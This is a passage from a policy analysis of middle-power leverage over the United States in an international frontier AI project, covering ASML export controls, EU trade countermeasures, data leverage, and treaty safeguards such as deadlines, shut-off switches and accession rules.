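The interviews suggest a different explanation. The governments had agreed on the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked some export licences soon after the Americans noticed how much ASML was shipping. The United States could also have applied its own export rules to ASML at any time, because the machines contain American technology. The former American officials said they held back mainly because President Biden wanted to work with allies, not coerce them. None of them cited fear of Dutch retaliation.

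Dylan concludes that a country has real leverage only if the leading power cannot easily replace what the country controls, would lose more from a cutoff than the country would, and could not defeat the cutoff by retaliating in other areas. ASML meets only the first condition. It makes EUV machines under an American licence, and their light source comes from a subsidiary in San Diego. The United States could also retaliate through finance or defence.

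This is only one case, and the Dutch were resisting a request to restrict sales to China, not threatening to cut off the United States. Former American officials also have some reason to play down any pressure they felt. Dylan expects ASML to become a bigger bottleneck as demand for chips grows, which could make a future threat more powerful.

Carrying out the threat would still be awkward, because the Dutch would have to cut off Taiwan as well to hurt American AI companies badly. ASML's largest customer is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*. Customers' existing machines would keep working for a while, but they depend on ASML's engineers for maintenance, so withdrawing the engineers would do damage sooner than refusing new orders.

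Using the threat might also weaken it. *The Limits of Leverage* points out that ASML has few buyers and relies heavily on data from machines in use to stay ahead. Chinese engineers had reportedly built a prototype EUV machine by December 2025. It was not commercially viable, but ORF Middle East's *ASML Bottleneck* takes it as a sign that sustained pressure can speed up a rival's development.

#### Customers and data

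European governments could instead restrict sales of American AI. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument allows it to answer economic pressure with countermeasures such as tariffs. Innovation Origins reported that a Dutch politician filed a motion to invoke the instrument over American limits on ASML before the instrument had taken effect. Governments can apply such measures gradually, perhaps starting with public contracts, so they are easier to use as a threat than a ban on chip machines.

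But banning the best models would also hurt European companies that use them. A lagging joint model could not win many concessions by itself, but it would make the threat of a ban more believable if it gave those companies an acceptable substitute, and this may be its best use. Market access therefore seems the most practical source of leverage, although there is less evidence about how well it works than there is for ASML.

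Some countries could use industrial or military data as leverage. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers' most realistic opening is in AI for factories and other physical industries. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, objects that offering Europe's industrial strengths to American laboratories in return for access to their models would make Europe more dependent.

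Ukraine plans to let partners train AI on its battlefield videos without taking possession of them, according to Lawfare. Partners would keep whatever their models had learned, but Ukraine would retain some bargaining power because it could refuse to let them use newer videos. Members of a joint project could do something similar by lending the project compute in their own data centres instead of shipping chips abroad.

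### Keeping an early bargain fair

Followers may accept poor terms early because the terms would be worse later. Several safeguards could protect them, but each has a weakness.

An interim treaty lets members start before they agree on permanent terms. Cihon and colleagues say that periodic renegotiation and clauses that end a treaty on a set date have often helped institutions adapt. Forethought's draft requires permanent terms within five years after AGI is developed, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. This deadline is dangerous for followers because five years after AGI, the United States may not need their agreement to anything. Members might also dispute when the five years began, since the draft leaves unclear cases to an expert committee.

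The draft doesn't explain what would happen if the members missed the deadline. If the interim terms continued, the United States could stall. If they expired, whoever controlled most of the data centres could take the technology and leave. It would be safer to renegotiate before AGI, perhaps when models reach an agreed level of ability, and to transfer some votes automatically to the smaller members if the talks failed. The United States would probably resist that clause, but it has less reason to while it is unsure how large its lead will be.

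Shut-off switches give founders leverage after they have contributed their money and staff. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that even allies may avoid chips that somebody else can turn off remotely, and recommends requiring several governments to authorise a shutdown. That protects the project from blackmail by one founder, but it also prevents a small country from protecting itself alone. A switch is also useless if the United States has already copied the model to data centres outside the project or disabled the equipment on its own territory.

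The location of the data centres matters as much as who controls the switches. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests judging an agreement's stability by how much the first country to break it would improve its chance of winning the race. If the American government seized the half of MacAskill's project on its own territory and the other founders shut down the rest, the United States might still have more compute than any rival. Spreading the data centres more evenly would reduce the temptation to break the agreement, but it would also make the project less attractive to Washington.

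Staged equity lets countries join later and raises money for each training run. But the countries that bought first would hold the early votes, and shares would probably become more expensive if the project succeeded, so a poor country could have the right to join but be unable to afford it. Founders could set aside shares at a fixed price, but they would give up money that the project might need for its next model.

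Founders can use an accession clause to promise newcomers the same rights as existing members. WAICO says any state may join, and a frontier project could publish similar conditions, but applying them would be difficult. Under MacAskill's draft, a two-thirds vote decides whether a country is "in good standing", and founders could use that vote to exclude a country they disliked. Automatic entry would remove that risk but could force the project to admit a government it suspected of spying.

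The coalition of democracies in MacAskill's plan could demand stronger vetoes and make more serious threats than its members could separately, but it would take time to form. Suppose its threats would cut the leader's expected points in the payoff example by 20. If the coalition were ready immediately, those points would fall from 80 to 60, and the leader's minimum share would fall from 67.4% to 50.5%. If the leader's expected points rose to 95 while the members were organising, the same threats would reduce them to 75, and the leader's minimum share would be 63.2%.

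Washington could also offer coalition members separate deals. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June 2026 while lobbying against an American bill that would let Washington block some of ASML's sales to China. A coalition would want the Dutch to threaten ASML's American sales, but Washington could offer to drop the bill if they refused.
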